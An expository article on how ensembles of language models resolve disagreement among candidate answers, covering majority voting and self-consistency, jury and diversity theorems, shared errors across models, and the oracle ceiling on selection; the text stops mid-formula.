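# Ensembles of language models that resolve conflicts by analysing differences between candidate answers

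## What an ensemble of language models does when its members disagree

An ensemble of language models is a set of models, or of runs of one model, that answer the same question so that a procedure can combine their answers into one. Combining imperfect predictors is an old practice in machine learning. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), argues for extending it to language models because single models still make errors and different models have different strengths.

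The members of an ensemble often disagree. The usual remedy is a vote, which returns the most common answer without examining how the answers differ. Other methods find the point where the answers differ, test or judge that point, and then pick one answer or write a new one.

### Why the answers differ

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same question yields the same answer every time. The software can instead draw the next token at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Each token depends on everything before it, so one different word early in a calculation can change the final result.

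A setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters. If token i has score uᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T).

If two tokens have scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 88% at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2. Higher temperatures therefore give more varied answers, but Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that their average quality may fall. To limit this loss of quality, practitioners usually exclude very unlikely tokens before the draw, keeping either a fixed number of top tokens (top-k sampling) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold (top-p sampling).

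Different models also disagree because their developers chose different architectures and sizes, trained them on different data, and tuned them afterwards with different examples and feedback. Sampling one model repeatedly cannot reproduce the effects of these differences. For example, if a model never learned a fact, running it forty times will not supply the fact, but another model may have learned it.

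### Combining before, during or after the answer

Chen and colleagues classify ensembles by when they combine models relative to inference, which means running a model to produce an answer. In an ensemble before inference, a router sends the question to the one model it predicts will do best. This produces only one answer, so there is no conflict to resolve.

In an ensemble during inference, the models write a single text together. At each step the software averages their probabilities for the next token, or takes the token that one of them proposes, and feeds the result back to all of them. The models can still disagree, but only about the next few words. Averaging is difficult in practice because different models split text into different tokens.

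An ensemble after inference works on the models' complete answers. Most methods that analyse the differences between answers are of this kind, since they need whole answers to compare. They require a lot of computation, because generating five answers from one model takes roughly five times as much as generating one. A variant called a cascade saves some of this computation by starting with a small model and calling a larger one only when necessary. In a cascade designed by Yue and colleagues (2024), the question goes to the stronger model if the answers from repeated runs disagree too much.

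### From a pool of candidates to one output

An ensemble after inference first generates a pool of candidates, each of which is one answer from one run of one model. It then compares the candidates. Finally, an aggregator, which may be a vote, a formula, a program or another model, resolves the conflict and produces one output from the pool.

To compare answers, the program has to recognise when two that are written differently mean the same thing. Xiao and Zhu give the example of three friends who each flip a fair coin, where the question is how likely exactly one head is. Of three sampled answers, one reaches 3/8 by listing the outcomes, another reaches 0.375 with the binomial formula, and the third is 1/3, which is wrong. A program that compared only the raw text would find no majority, so it has to treat 3/8 and 0.375 as the same number for the correct answer to win by two to one. Essays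 and summaries can't be tested for equality this way, so aggregators for open-ended text use measures of similarity instead, such as the overlap in wording between two answers.

The aggregator can then resolve the conflict in several ways. One is selection, which returns one of the candidates unchanged. A majority vote, for example, selects the answer that the most candidates give, even if they are fewer than half. Another is synthesis, in which a model reads several candidates and writes a new answer.

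A small calculation, which Xiao and Zhu use to illustrate step-by-step reasoning, shows how much depends on this choice. A customer buys three pairs of shoes at 40 dollars each and two shirts at 20 dollars each, with 10% off the total. The right answer is 144 dollars. Suppose that five candidates come back as A, A, A, B and C:

- A, given three times, is 160 dollars. These candidates add up the prices correctly but forget the discount.
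- B is 144 dollars and is right.
- C is 108 dollars. This candidate applies the discount but leaves out the shirts.

A majority vote returns A, which is wrong, while a perfect selector returns B. The result of synthesis can vary. The model that reads the five candidates may include the missing discount and write 144, repeat the answer that three of them share and write 160, or make a new mistake. Unlike a selector, it could also reach 144 without B in the pool, by combining the full total in A with the discount in C.

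This pool is a minority-correct case, a question on which the most common answer is wrong but at least one candidate is right. The share of such questions is the most that better selection can gain over voting. A perfect selector's score is called oracle accuracy, the share of questions on which at least one candidate is right. If a vote is right on 70% of questions and oracle accuracy is 85%, then 15% of questions are minority-correct cases.

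A real selector doesn't have the answer key, so it needs other evidence to prefer B over A. The best evidence comes from a verifier, a check outside the vote that tests whether an answer is correct, such as a test suite for a program, a database that can run a query, or a proof checker. Where no verifier exists for the whole answer, the differences between the candidates can still narrow the problem. A and B agree up to the total of 160 dollars and first differ at the discount, so the conflict is over whether the order carries a discount, which a reader can settle by rereading the question.

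A common substitute is a model trained to score answers. In Best-of-N, the ensemble generates N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Xiao and Zhu warn that a weak scorer can easily give a high score to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In their example, a model solves 2x + 4 = 10 by halving 10 to get 5 and subtracting 2 to get 3, which is the correct answer reached by a nonsensical method. Majority voting has the same weakness, because it counts this candidate as a vote for 3.

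### Three things called diversity

Researchers often credit an ensemble's success to the diversity of its candidates, and there is a mathematical argument for why diversity helps. But they use "diversity" to mean three different things.

In an ensemble with model diversity, the candidate answers come from models that were trained differently, in the hope that one model will correctly answer questions that another gets wrong.

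Another is diversity of reasoning within one model. Sampling at a moderate temperature produces several routes to an answer, as in the coin example, where one run listed the outcomes and another applied a formula. Changing the prompt, for instance by rewording the instruction or reordering the worked examples, has a similar purpose. All these runs share the same knowledge and blind spots.

The word can also describe a shortlist. Some methods generate a pool of candidates and keep only a few, chosen to differ from one another. According to Chen and colleagues, LLM-TOPLA (Tekin and colleagues, 2024) picks the most diverse subset of answers and passes it to a model that writes the final answer. In the shoe-shop example, a shortlist of the three most popular candidates would be A, A, A, and one chosen for diversity would be A, B, C. The second includes the right answer. However, it contains only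 answers already in the pool, and it hides the fact that three candidates gave A, which is useful information on most easy questions.

Evidence that one kind of diversity helps does not show that another kind does. An experiment in which forty runs of one model beat a single run does not show whether five different models would do better still. A method for choosing a varied shortlist can fail simply because none of the candidates it chooses from is correct.

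### Self-consistency, the baseline

The standard form of voting for language models is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. Self-consistency samples many chains of reasoning for the same question, extracts the final answer from each, discards the reasoning and returns the most frequent answer. Given candidate answers a₁ to aₘ, it returns the answer a that maximises the count Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

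The method requires no training, second model or human labels. However, a program must be able to match the answers, and Wang and colleagues restricted the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers.

In 2022, a vote over 40 sampled chains of reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B well above that of a single greedy answer. Its score rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on the commonsense questions of StrategyQA. Five or ten samples were enough for most of the improvement. On GSM8K, sampling different chains also helped a smaller model, LaMDA-137B, more than reordering the prompt's examples did. It scored 17.1% with one greedy answer, 19.2% with a vote over 40 reorderings, and 27.7% with a vote over 40 sampled chains.

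Wang and colleagues also tried voting across different models, but PaLM-540B and LaMDA-137B together scored only 36.9% on GSM8K, much worse than self-consistency. This is weak evidence against mixed ensembles. When two models disagree, the vote is tied, and breaking ties at random gives the average of their separate scores, here 36.8%. The experiment also paired a strong model with a far weaker one and gave each a single vote, while the self-consistency result used 40 votes from the strong model alone.

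Voting works because right answers tend to match each other, while wrong ones tend to differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a vote can therefore succeed even when a single run is right only 30% of the time. Out of 40 samples, about 12 would then give the right answer. If no wrong answer appears in more than 10% of the samples, the most common one gets at most about 4 votes, and the right answer wins. But if one wrong answer appears in 45% of the samples, it gets about 18 votes and wins. Drawing more samples makes this error more certain, because a large vote reliably selects the model's most common answer, whether or not it is true.

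On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. A 64-way vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a single sample often had little chance of being right on the questions where voting made things worse. When the most common answer is right, voting can turn a modest chance into near certainty, and on a few questions accuracy rose by as much as 66 or 70 percentage points.

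Voting helps stronger models less. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models, using another model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, 20 samples improved the smaller Flash-Lite model by 0.4 percentage points at about 20 times the cost. Loo ran that model on only 250 questions, so the gain is one question. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6%. Loo considers this a poor return on 15 times the tokens, but it eliminated four fifths of the errors, which may well be worth the extra tokens where mistakes have serious consequences.

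Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, explains more carefully why the gains have shrunk. He drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks from Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a long chain of reasoning on the same weights. With reasoning, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match, which makes voting less effective. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But reasoning also made the models right more often. How the wrong answers are spread can decide a vote only when fewer than half of the samples are correct, and the share of such questions fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Across a wider group of eight model configurations on MATH-500, voting over eight samples improved accuracy over a single sample by 1.1 percentage points with reasoning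 and 3.5 without it. In both cases, the gain equalled about a quarter of the remaining errors.

In two studies, giving more weight to the candidates in which the model shows more confidence did not improve on a plain majority vote. Wang and colleagues weighted each chain by the probability the model assigned to it, and their best weighted version scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain count. Althoubi later tested seven confidence-weighted methods on the eight configurations and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted votes returned the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

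## Why a diverse group can beat its best member and its majority

The case for counting votes rests on the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns voters who choose between two answers, one right and one wrong. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p and that their errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong doesn't help predict whether the others are. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

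If three voters are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With 11 such voters, the majority is right 92.2% of the time, and with 21, 97.4%.

By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when each voter is usually wrong. If p is the probability that each voter is right, a majority of three improves on a single voter by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of 21 only 17.4%. Voting also lowered the expected accuracy on more than half of Bahuguna's graduate-level science questions. The threshold is one half only when there are two possible answers, and it is lower when the wrong votes are spread over several.

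*Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) extended the result to groups of unequal competence. But a majority that is more accurate than its average member can still be less accurate than its best one. If three independent voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the first voter alone. The majority's answer differs from the first voter's only when the other two both disagree with it, so voting helps only if the pair is more likely to be right in those cases. This requires the product of the two weaker voters' odds of being right, p/(1 − p), to exceed the strongest voter's odds. Here the product is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the strongest voter's odds are 9.

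### When voters share their errors

Independence is a strong assumption for language models because they learn from much of the same text. The error correlation ρ measures how closely two voters' errors are related. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together.

Suppose that on half of all questions every voter copies the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the other half they answer independently with the same accuracy. Then ρ is 0.5, and a majority of three is right 74.2% of the time, compared with 78.4% if all votes were independent. Extra voters help only on the independent half, so no group, however large, can exceed 85%. Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, studied how much votes can depend on each other before the theorem fails. He later showed that the majority's accuracy still approaches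 100% as the group grows if the average covariance between votes (correlation before rescaling) is small enough. In the example, the average covariance stays the same however many voters join, so accuracy remains capped at 85%.

The pattern of shared errors matters as well as the amount. Imagine ten yes-or-no questions and three voters who each get three of them wrong:

| How the errors fall | Majority vote | Oracle accuracy |
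|---|---|---|
| Each voter fails on different questions | 100% | 100% |
| All three fail on the same questions | 70% | 70% |
| Two voters fail together on each of four questions, and one fails alone on a fifth | 60% | 100% |

In the last row, the majority vote does worse than each of its members, although at least one member is right on each question. The vote does better in the row above, even though the average error correlation is 1 there and only about 0.2 in the last row. Four of the ten questions in the last row are minority-correct cases, so a procedure that could identify a correct member would gain 40 percentage points over the vote. In the second row, it would gain nothing.

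### What disagreement is worth when the answers are numbers

For numerical predictions there is an exact account of how disagreement helps. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, considered several neural networks that each predict a number, with the weighted average of their predictions as the group's output. Let f be the true value, vᵢ the prediction of network i, wᵢ its weight, and v̄ the weighted average, with positive weights that add up to one. To see how the errors are related, split each network's error into two parts:

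vᵢ − f = (vᵢ − v̄) + (v̄ − f).

Squaring both sides and taking the weighted average gives

Σᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ − f)² = Σᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)² + 2(v̄ − f) Σᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ − v̄) + (v̄ − f)².

The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

(v̄ − f)² = Σᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ − f)² − Σᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)².

The squared error of an ensemble's mean prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus their ambiguity, Krogh and Vedelsby's term for the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. If two networks predict 4 and 10 and the truth is 6, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their mean prediction is 7, and each prediction is 3 away from it, so the ambiguity is 9. The squared error of the mean is therefore 10 − 9 = 1, smaller than that of either network.

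If the predictions are instead 8 and 10, the individual squared errors are still 4 and 16, but both networks have overshot. The spread falls to 1 and the squared error of the mean rises to 9, so the first network alone is more accurate than the average. The squared error of the mean can never exceed the members' average squared error, but the identity doesn't guarantee that it is lower than the best member's.

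More disagreement helps only when it increases the spread by more than it increases the average squared error of the individual predictions. If the predictions are 4 and 12 instead of 4 and 10, the spread rises to 16, but the average individual error rises by more, so the squared error of their mean rises to 4.

The decomposition also makes disagreement a warning of error. Since a squared error cannot be negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as their spread, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. If networks disagree widely, some of them must be badly wrong, although networks that agree may all share the same mistake. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples. They repeatedly drew 800 random inputs, obtained the correct value only for the input on which five networks disagreed most, and added that example to the training set.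 The networks learned a simple function with significantly less error than networks trained on randomly chosen examples.

### Why the identity fails for votes

Answers put to a vote cannot be meaningfully averaged. Many are words or programs, and even with numbers such as 3/8 and 1/3, the midpoint is not a compromise between a right answer and a wrong one. Each answer can only be scored as right (error 0) or wrong (error 1), and the identity does not hold for that measure.

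Suppose three voters split two to one on a yes-or-no question, so that one third of them disagree with the majority. If the majority is right, the average error is 1/3, and the majority's error is the average minus the disagreement, 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. If the majority is wrong, the average error is 2/3, and the majority's error is the average plus the disagreement, 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. The same amount of disagreement therefore makes the majority better than the average voter in the first case and worse in the second, and the vote count cannot show which case applies.

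No formula of the same kind works for the vote. *Combining Predictors* proves that only one family of error measures, derived from a standard class of probability distributions, splits up in this way, and counting right and wrong answers is not in that family. The decomposition still applies if the models report a probability for each possible answer, the ensemble averages those probabilities, and the score is squared error. It then describes the quality of the averaged probabilities, but does not determine whether the answer with the highest average probability is correct.

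### Searching in turn: the Hong–Page theorem

A different argument for diversity drops both voting and averaging. In Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, the members search for a good solution together. One agent improves the current solution until it gets stuck, another starts from there, and the group stops only when nobody can find an improvement. Their theorem assumes the following:

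- All agents use the same measure of quality, and one solution is the best.
- An agent never replaces a solution with a worse one, and running the same agent again from where it stopped changes nothing.
- No agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one agent in the population can find an improvement.
- One agent has a higher average score than every other.

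Suppose agents are drawn at random from the population, and the same one can be drawn more than once. By the theorem, with probability one, there are two group sizes, N₁ and a larger N, such that N₁ randomly drawn agents outperform the best N₁ agents out of N drawn. For every solution short of the best, a large enough random group will contain an agent who can improve on it, so the group reaches the best solution from any starting point. If N is large enough, the best N₁ of the N agents are all copies of the single best agent, who by assumption sometimes fails to find the best solution.

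Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. There are four solutions and three agents, and the table lists where each agent stops:

| Starting solution | Quality | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

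If all four starting points are equally likely, agent 1 scores 0.75 on average and the other two about 0.69. Starting from a, agent 1 gets no further than b. Agent 2 can't move from a, but it can move from b to c, and agent 1 can then move from c to d. Agents 1 and 2 together reach d from every starting point and score 1, while any number of copies of agent 1 still score 0.75.

Individual test scores don't show how well agents work together. Agent 3 does as well as agent 2 when each works alone, but it adds nothing to agent 1 because it never improves a solution where agent 1 is stuck. Agents 2 and 3 together score 0.81, which is higher than the best agent scores alone.

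In the same example, searching in turn also beats combining finished answers. If the three agents start from the same solution, work alone and vote on where they stopped, the vote scores 0.69, below agent 1. A perfect selector that took the best of the three answers would score 0.81. Passing the solution from agent to agent scores 1, because agents can build on progress they could not have made themselves. In practice, passing solutions along is not guaranteed to work better. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) found in simulations and experiments with people that the better method depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

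Hong and Page supported their theorem with a simulation. They placed 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent was a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. The agent (1, 4, 11), for instance, checked the points 1, 4 and 11 steps ahead in rotation, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three steps led to one. Over 50 trials, ten randomly chosen agents working in turn reached an average value of 94.5, against 92.6 for the ten best agents. The best agents tended to use the same few step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

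However, the agents in the random group were only slightly less able than the best agents. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Because the agents were so evenly matched, the result gives little reason to expect that a strong language model would gain from being combined with a much weaker one.

### Thompson's critique and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised both the theorem and the simulation. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), she argues that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Those assumptions already imply that all the agents together always succeed, that the best agent alone sometimes fails, and that extra copies of an agent add nothing, so the full group must beat copies of the best agent.

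She illustrates the two group sizes with six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every agent at least once, so the random group contains all six. Ten thousand throws will pick the best agent far more than fifty times, so the "fifty best" are fifty copies of it. Employers can't hire the same person fifty times, and the random group, which wins, also includes the best agent.

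Thompson also found a gap in the proof. Hong and Page require that some agent moves at every solution except the best, and they treat every move as an improvement. In her counterexample, two solutions tie for second place. Two of the agents only move between these solutions and the third stays put, so a group that starts at either solution never reaches the best one. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same quality.

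She objected that the simulation demonstrates the usefulness of randomness, which computer scientists have exploited for decades. She built groups of ten agents that were as different as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) report two replies to Thompson in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Page (2015) replied that the problem with ties is easy to fix, and Kuehn (2017) argued that Thompson's other points do little damage to the way political theorists use the result. Neither reply makes the theorem less dependent on its assumptions, but even a theorem that follows easily from its assumptions is true wherever they hold. Its usefulness therefore depends on how often they hold, and Romaniega doubts that they often do. He argues that they really require someone with more ability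 at the points where the others fall short. Agent 2 fits that description at solution b, and an ensemble needs a member that does too.

Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 random landscapes (the circles of values that the agents search). An earlier version of their paper, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, tests Thompson's claim about randomness. Groups whose members repeated as few step lengths as possible beat random groups throughout. The two studies' results probably differ because they define diversity differently. On the measure that Thompson borrowed from Hong and Page, the agents (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are completely different, although they try the same three step lengths. Grim and colleagues count the distinct step lengths available to the group, which is closer to what helps a stuck search continue.

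But Grim and colleagues found that the "best" agents in the original simulation were mostly lucky. The correlation between an agent's score on one random landscape and its score on the next was only 0.16. When they made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values, the correlation rose above 0.9 and the best agents became something like experts. Groups of these experts then beat random groups, though often by a small margin. Diverse groups won again when the agents could choose from a wider range of step lengths.

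The outcome also depended on how the agents worked together. In a variant where all nine agents search at once and then restart from the best solution any of them has found, mixed groups beat both all-expert and all-random groups, and having three or four experts worked about best. This arrangement resembles an ensemble that generates several candidates, selects one and asks for improvements.

*Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023) presents a simpler model that avoids the copies Thompson objected to. Each problem calls on some of a fixed set of skills, and a team makes progress if any relevant skill works. Suppose two agents each have two skills that work half the time. If ten of 20 possible skills are relevant, the team makes progress about 62% of the time when the agents have the same two skills and about 70% when they have different ones. Raising either agent's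 ability also helps. Even with identical skills, the second agent helps somewhat because it may succeed where the first one failed. Repeated runs of a language model are more like these agents than Hong and Page's exact copies, since sampling can produce a different answer each time.

Researchers still disagree about the original model. Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics were wrong to dismiss the model's relevance to democracy. The replication in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. For language models, the simulations are best read as showing that the effect is possible. Experiments with real models and real questions are needed to measure how large it is.

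### When to believe the dissenter

Condorcet's result and Hong and Page's imply opposite responses to a member who disagrees with everyone else. If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time and split two to one, the pair is right in 70% of such cases, so a group with no other information should overrule the third. In the search example, the group should follow the lone agent. Only agent 2 finds c from b, and only agent 1 finds d from c, so the majority would have rejected both moves.

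The group can follow the lone agent because every agent recognises that c is better than b. Suppose instead that agent 3 wrongly prefers b to c, and the agents take turns in numerical order, starting from a. Agent 1 moves to b, agent 2 moves to c, and agent 3 moves back to b. Agent 1 can't move from b, so agent 2 moves to c again and the cycle repeats. One member's faulty measure of quality therefore keeps the whole group from reaching d.

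The political theorist Hélène Landemore applies the two arguments to different tasks. In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* she treats majority rule as a tool for prediction and deliberation as a tool for solving problems. This division makes sense if a solution can be checked once it is proposed, whereas a forecast can't be checked until the event. But many questions put to language models fall in between. Rereading the question settles the shoe-shop order, and a program that passes a demanding test suite can be chosen over any number that fail it. When a historical fact is disputed and no source is at hand, the dissenting candidate may be the only correct one, yet the group may have no reason to choose it.

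*The more the merrier?*, a study of human groups solving strategic and combinatorial problems, found that large groups may have no advantage on complex problems where it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is right. A larger group is more likely to contain someone with the right answer, but that person still has to be able to show that it is right.

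## How often models make the same mistakes, and the limit this sets

Software engineers studied shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the output most of them agree on. If failures are independent, two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs will fail together once in a million.

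Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of such tests expected if failures were independent.

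In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when the computer rounds the numbers. Others tested for only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

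Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle.

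Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times, while a group of three that voted failed 131 times. However, one program produced more than half of all the failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, so anyone who could have identified one of them would not have needed voting.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, covering 12 models, 224 contest problems, five languages and three prompt styles. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from one model, the share was only 24%. Mixing languages made less difference than mixing models, and varying the prompt made almost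 none.

An ensemble with a low percentage here can still be more reliable. Groups of five programs from the same model had a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. This is probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening, so their programs made up more of the same-model groups. Mixed groups gained more from voting, but their individual programs were weaker to begin with.

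### When two models give the same wrong answer

Wrong answers do more damage to a vote when models agree on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

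More accurate models shared more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different developers give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points. The origin of the models mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared developer added about 7 points, a shared base architecture about 8, and one standard deviation of extra accuracy in both models 5. Models from different developers can still make nearly all the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

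The questions themselves may partly explain why more accurate models share more errors. As models improve, a larger share of the questions they still miss have a very tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 of the roughly 12,000 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of those cases either the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. If two models both choose a correct answer that the key marks wrong, they count as sharing an error.

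The pattern also may not hold for code. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures than weaker models' failures did. A program can go wrong in many ways, while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers for models to share.

Repeated runs of one model also share errors. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined why in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They studied batches of 32 or 50 answers to the same question in which the most common answer was wrong. For each such batch, they used the other batches for that question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and compared the level of agreement with that in the real batch.

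For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both GPQA (multiple-choice science questions) and AIME (a mathematics competition with numerical answers). For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. The rest of the agreement is hard to interpret because the GPT-4.1 answers came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, while the open-weight models answered under one fixed procedure.

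Where the simulation fits, the runs behave like independent draws from one fixed distribution over answers, so a large majority shows only how likely the model is to give that answer. If the answer is wrong, correcting it requires a model with a different distribution or an external check.

### The ceiling on selection

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) argues that an ensemble is limited by β, the share of questions on which none of its models gives the right answer. Figures for pairs of models do not show this rate.

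The proof is short. A selection rule can only return one of the candidates, so on a question that every model gets wrong, its output is wrong too. This happens on a share β of the questions, and therefore

accuracy of any selection rule ≤ 1 − β.

A perfect selector reaches this limit, called the oracle accuracy, because it returns a right answer whenever at least one candidate is right. The limit was known long before language models, and it applies to majority votes, weighted votes, routers and cascades.

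The largest possible gain over the best single model follows directly. If that model's accuracy is a, the gain is at most

(1 − β) − a = (1 − a) − β,

which is the best model's error rate minus the all-wrong rate. Suppose the best model is wrong on 16% of questions and every model is wrong on 5%. Selection can then add at most 11 percentage points, all of them from questions on which the best model fails and some other model succeeds. A low β is therefore no promise of a large gain. If the best model is wrong on 3% of questions and β is 2%, a perfect selector gains a single point.

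Adding a model to the ensemble, or a second answer from a model already in it, can lower β but never raise it. The new answer may be correct on some of the questions that all the others missed, but it cannot add to those questions. A value of β therefore applies only to a specific set of models and number of answers from each.

The ceiling does not apply to synthesis, because a newly written answer does not have to match any candidate. In the shoe-shop example, a model could write the right answer even if B were missing from the pool.

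### Why correlations cannot reveal the ceiling

Developers often judge whether an ensemble is worth building by the average error correlation ρ between pairs of models. Chen shows with an example that this number cannot determine β. Take two ensembles of three models answering yes-or-no questions, and divide the questions into four equal groups:

| Quarter of the questions | Wrong in ensemble X | Wrong in ensemble Y |
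|---|---|---|
| First | No model | Models 1, 2 and 3 |
| Second | Models 1 and 2 | Model 3 |
| Third | Models 1 and 3 | Model 2 |
| Fourth | Models 2 and 3 | Model 1 |

In both ensembles, each model is wrong on half of the questions. Any two models are both wrong on one quarter of the questions, as expected if their errors were independent (1/2 × 1/2), so every pair has a correlation of zero. Yet β is 0 in ensemble X and 1/4 in ensemble Y. Accuracies and pairwise correlations are therefore not enough to distinguish the two ensembles.

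As in the earlier example with ten questions, the ensemble with the higher ceiling is less accurate under majority vote. Ensemble X has a ceiling of 100%, but on three quarters of the questions two models are wrong, so a majority vote is right only 25% of the time. Ensemble Y has a ceiling of 75%, and a majority vote is also right 75% of the time.

With more models, the gap between what correlations suggest and what actually happens can grow. Suppose that a share π of questions defeats every model, and that on the rest each of m models errs independently with probability α₀. Then

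β = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ.

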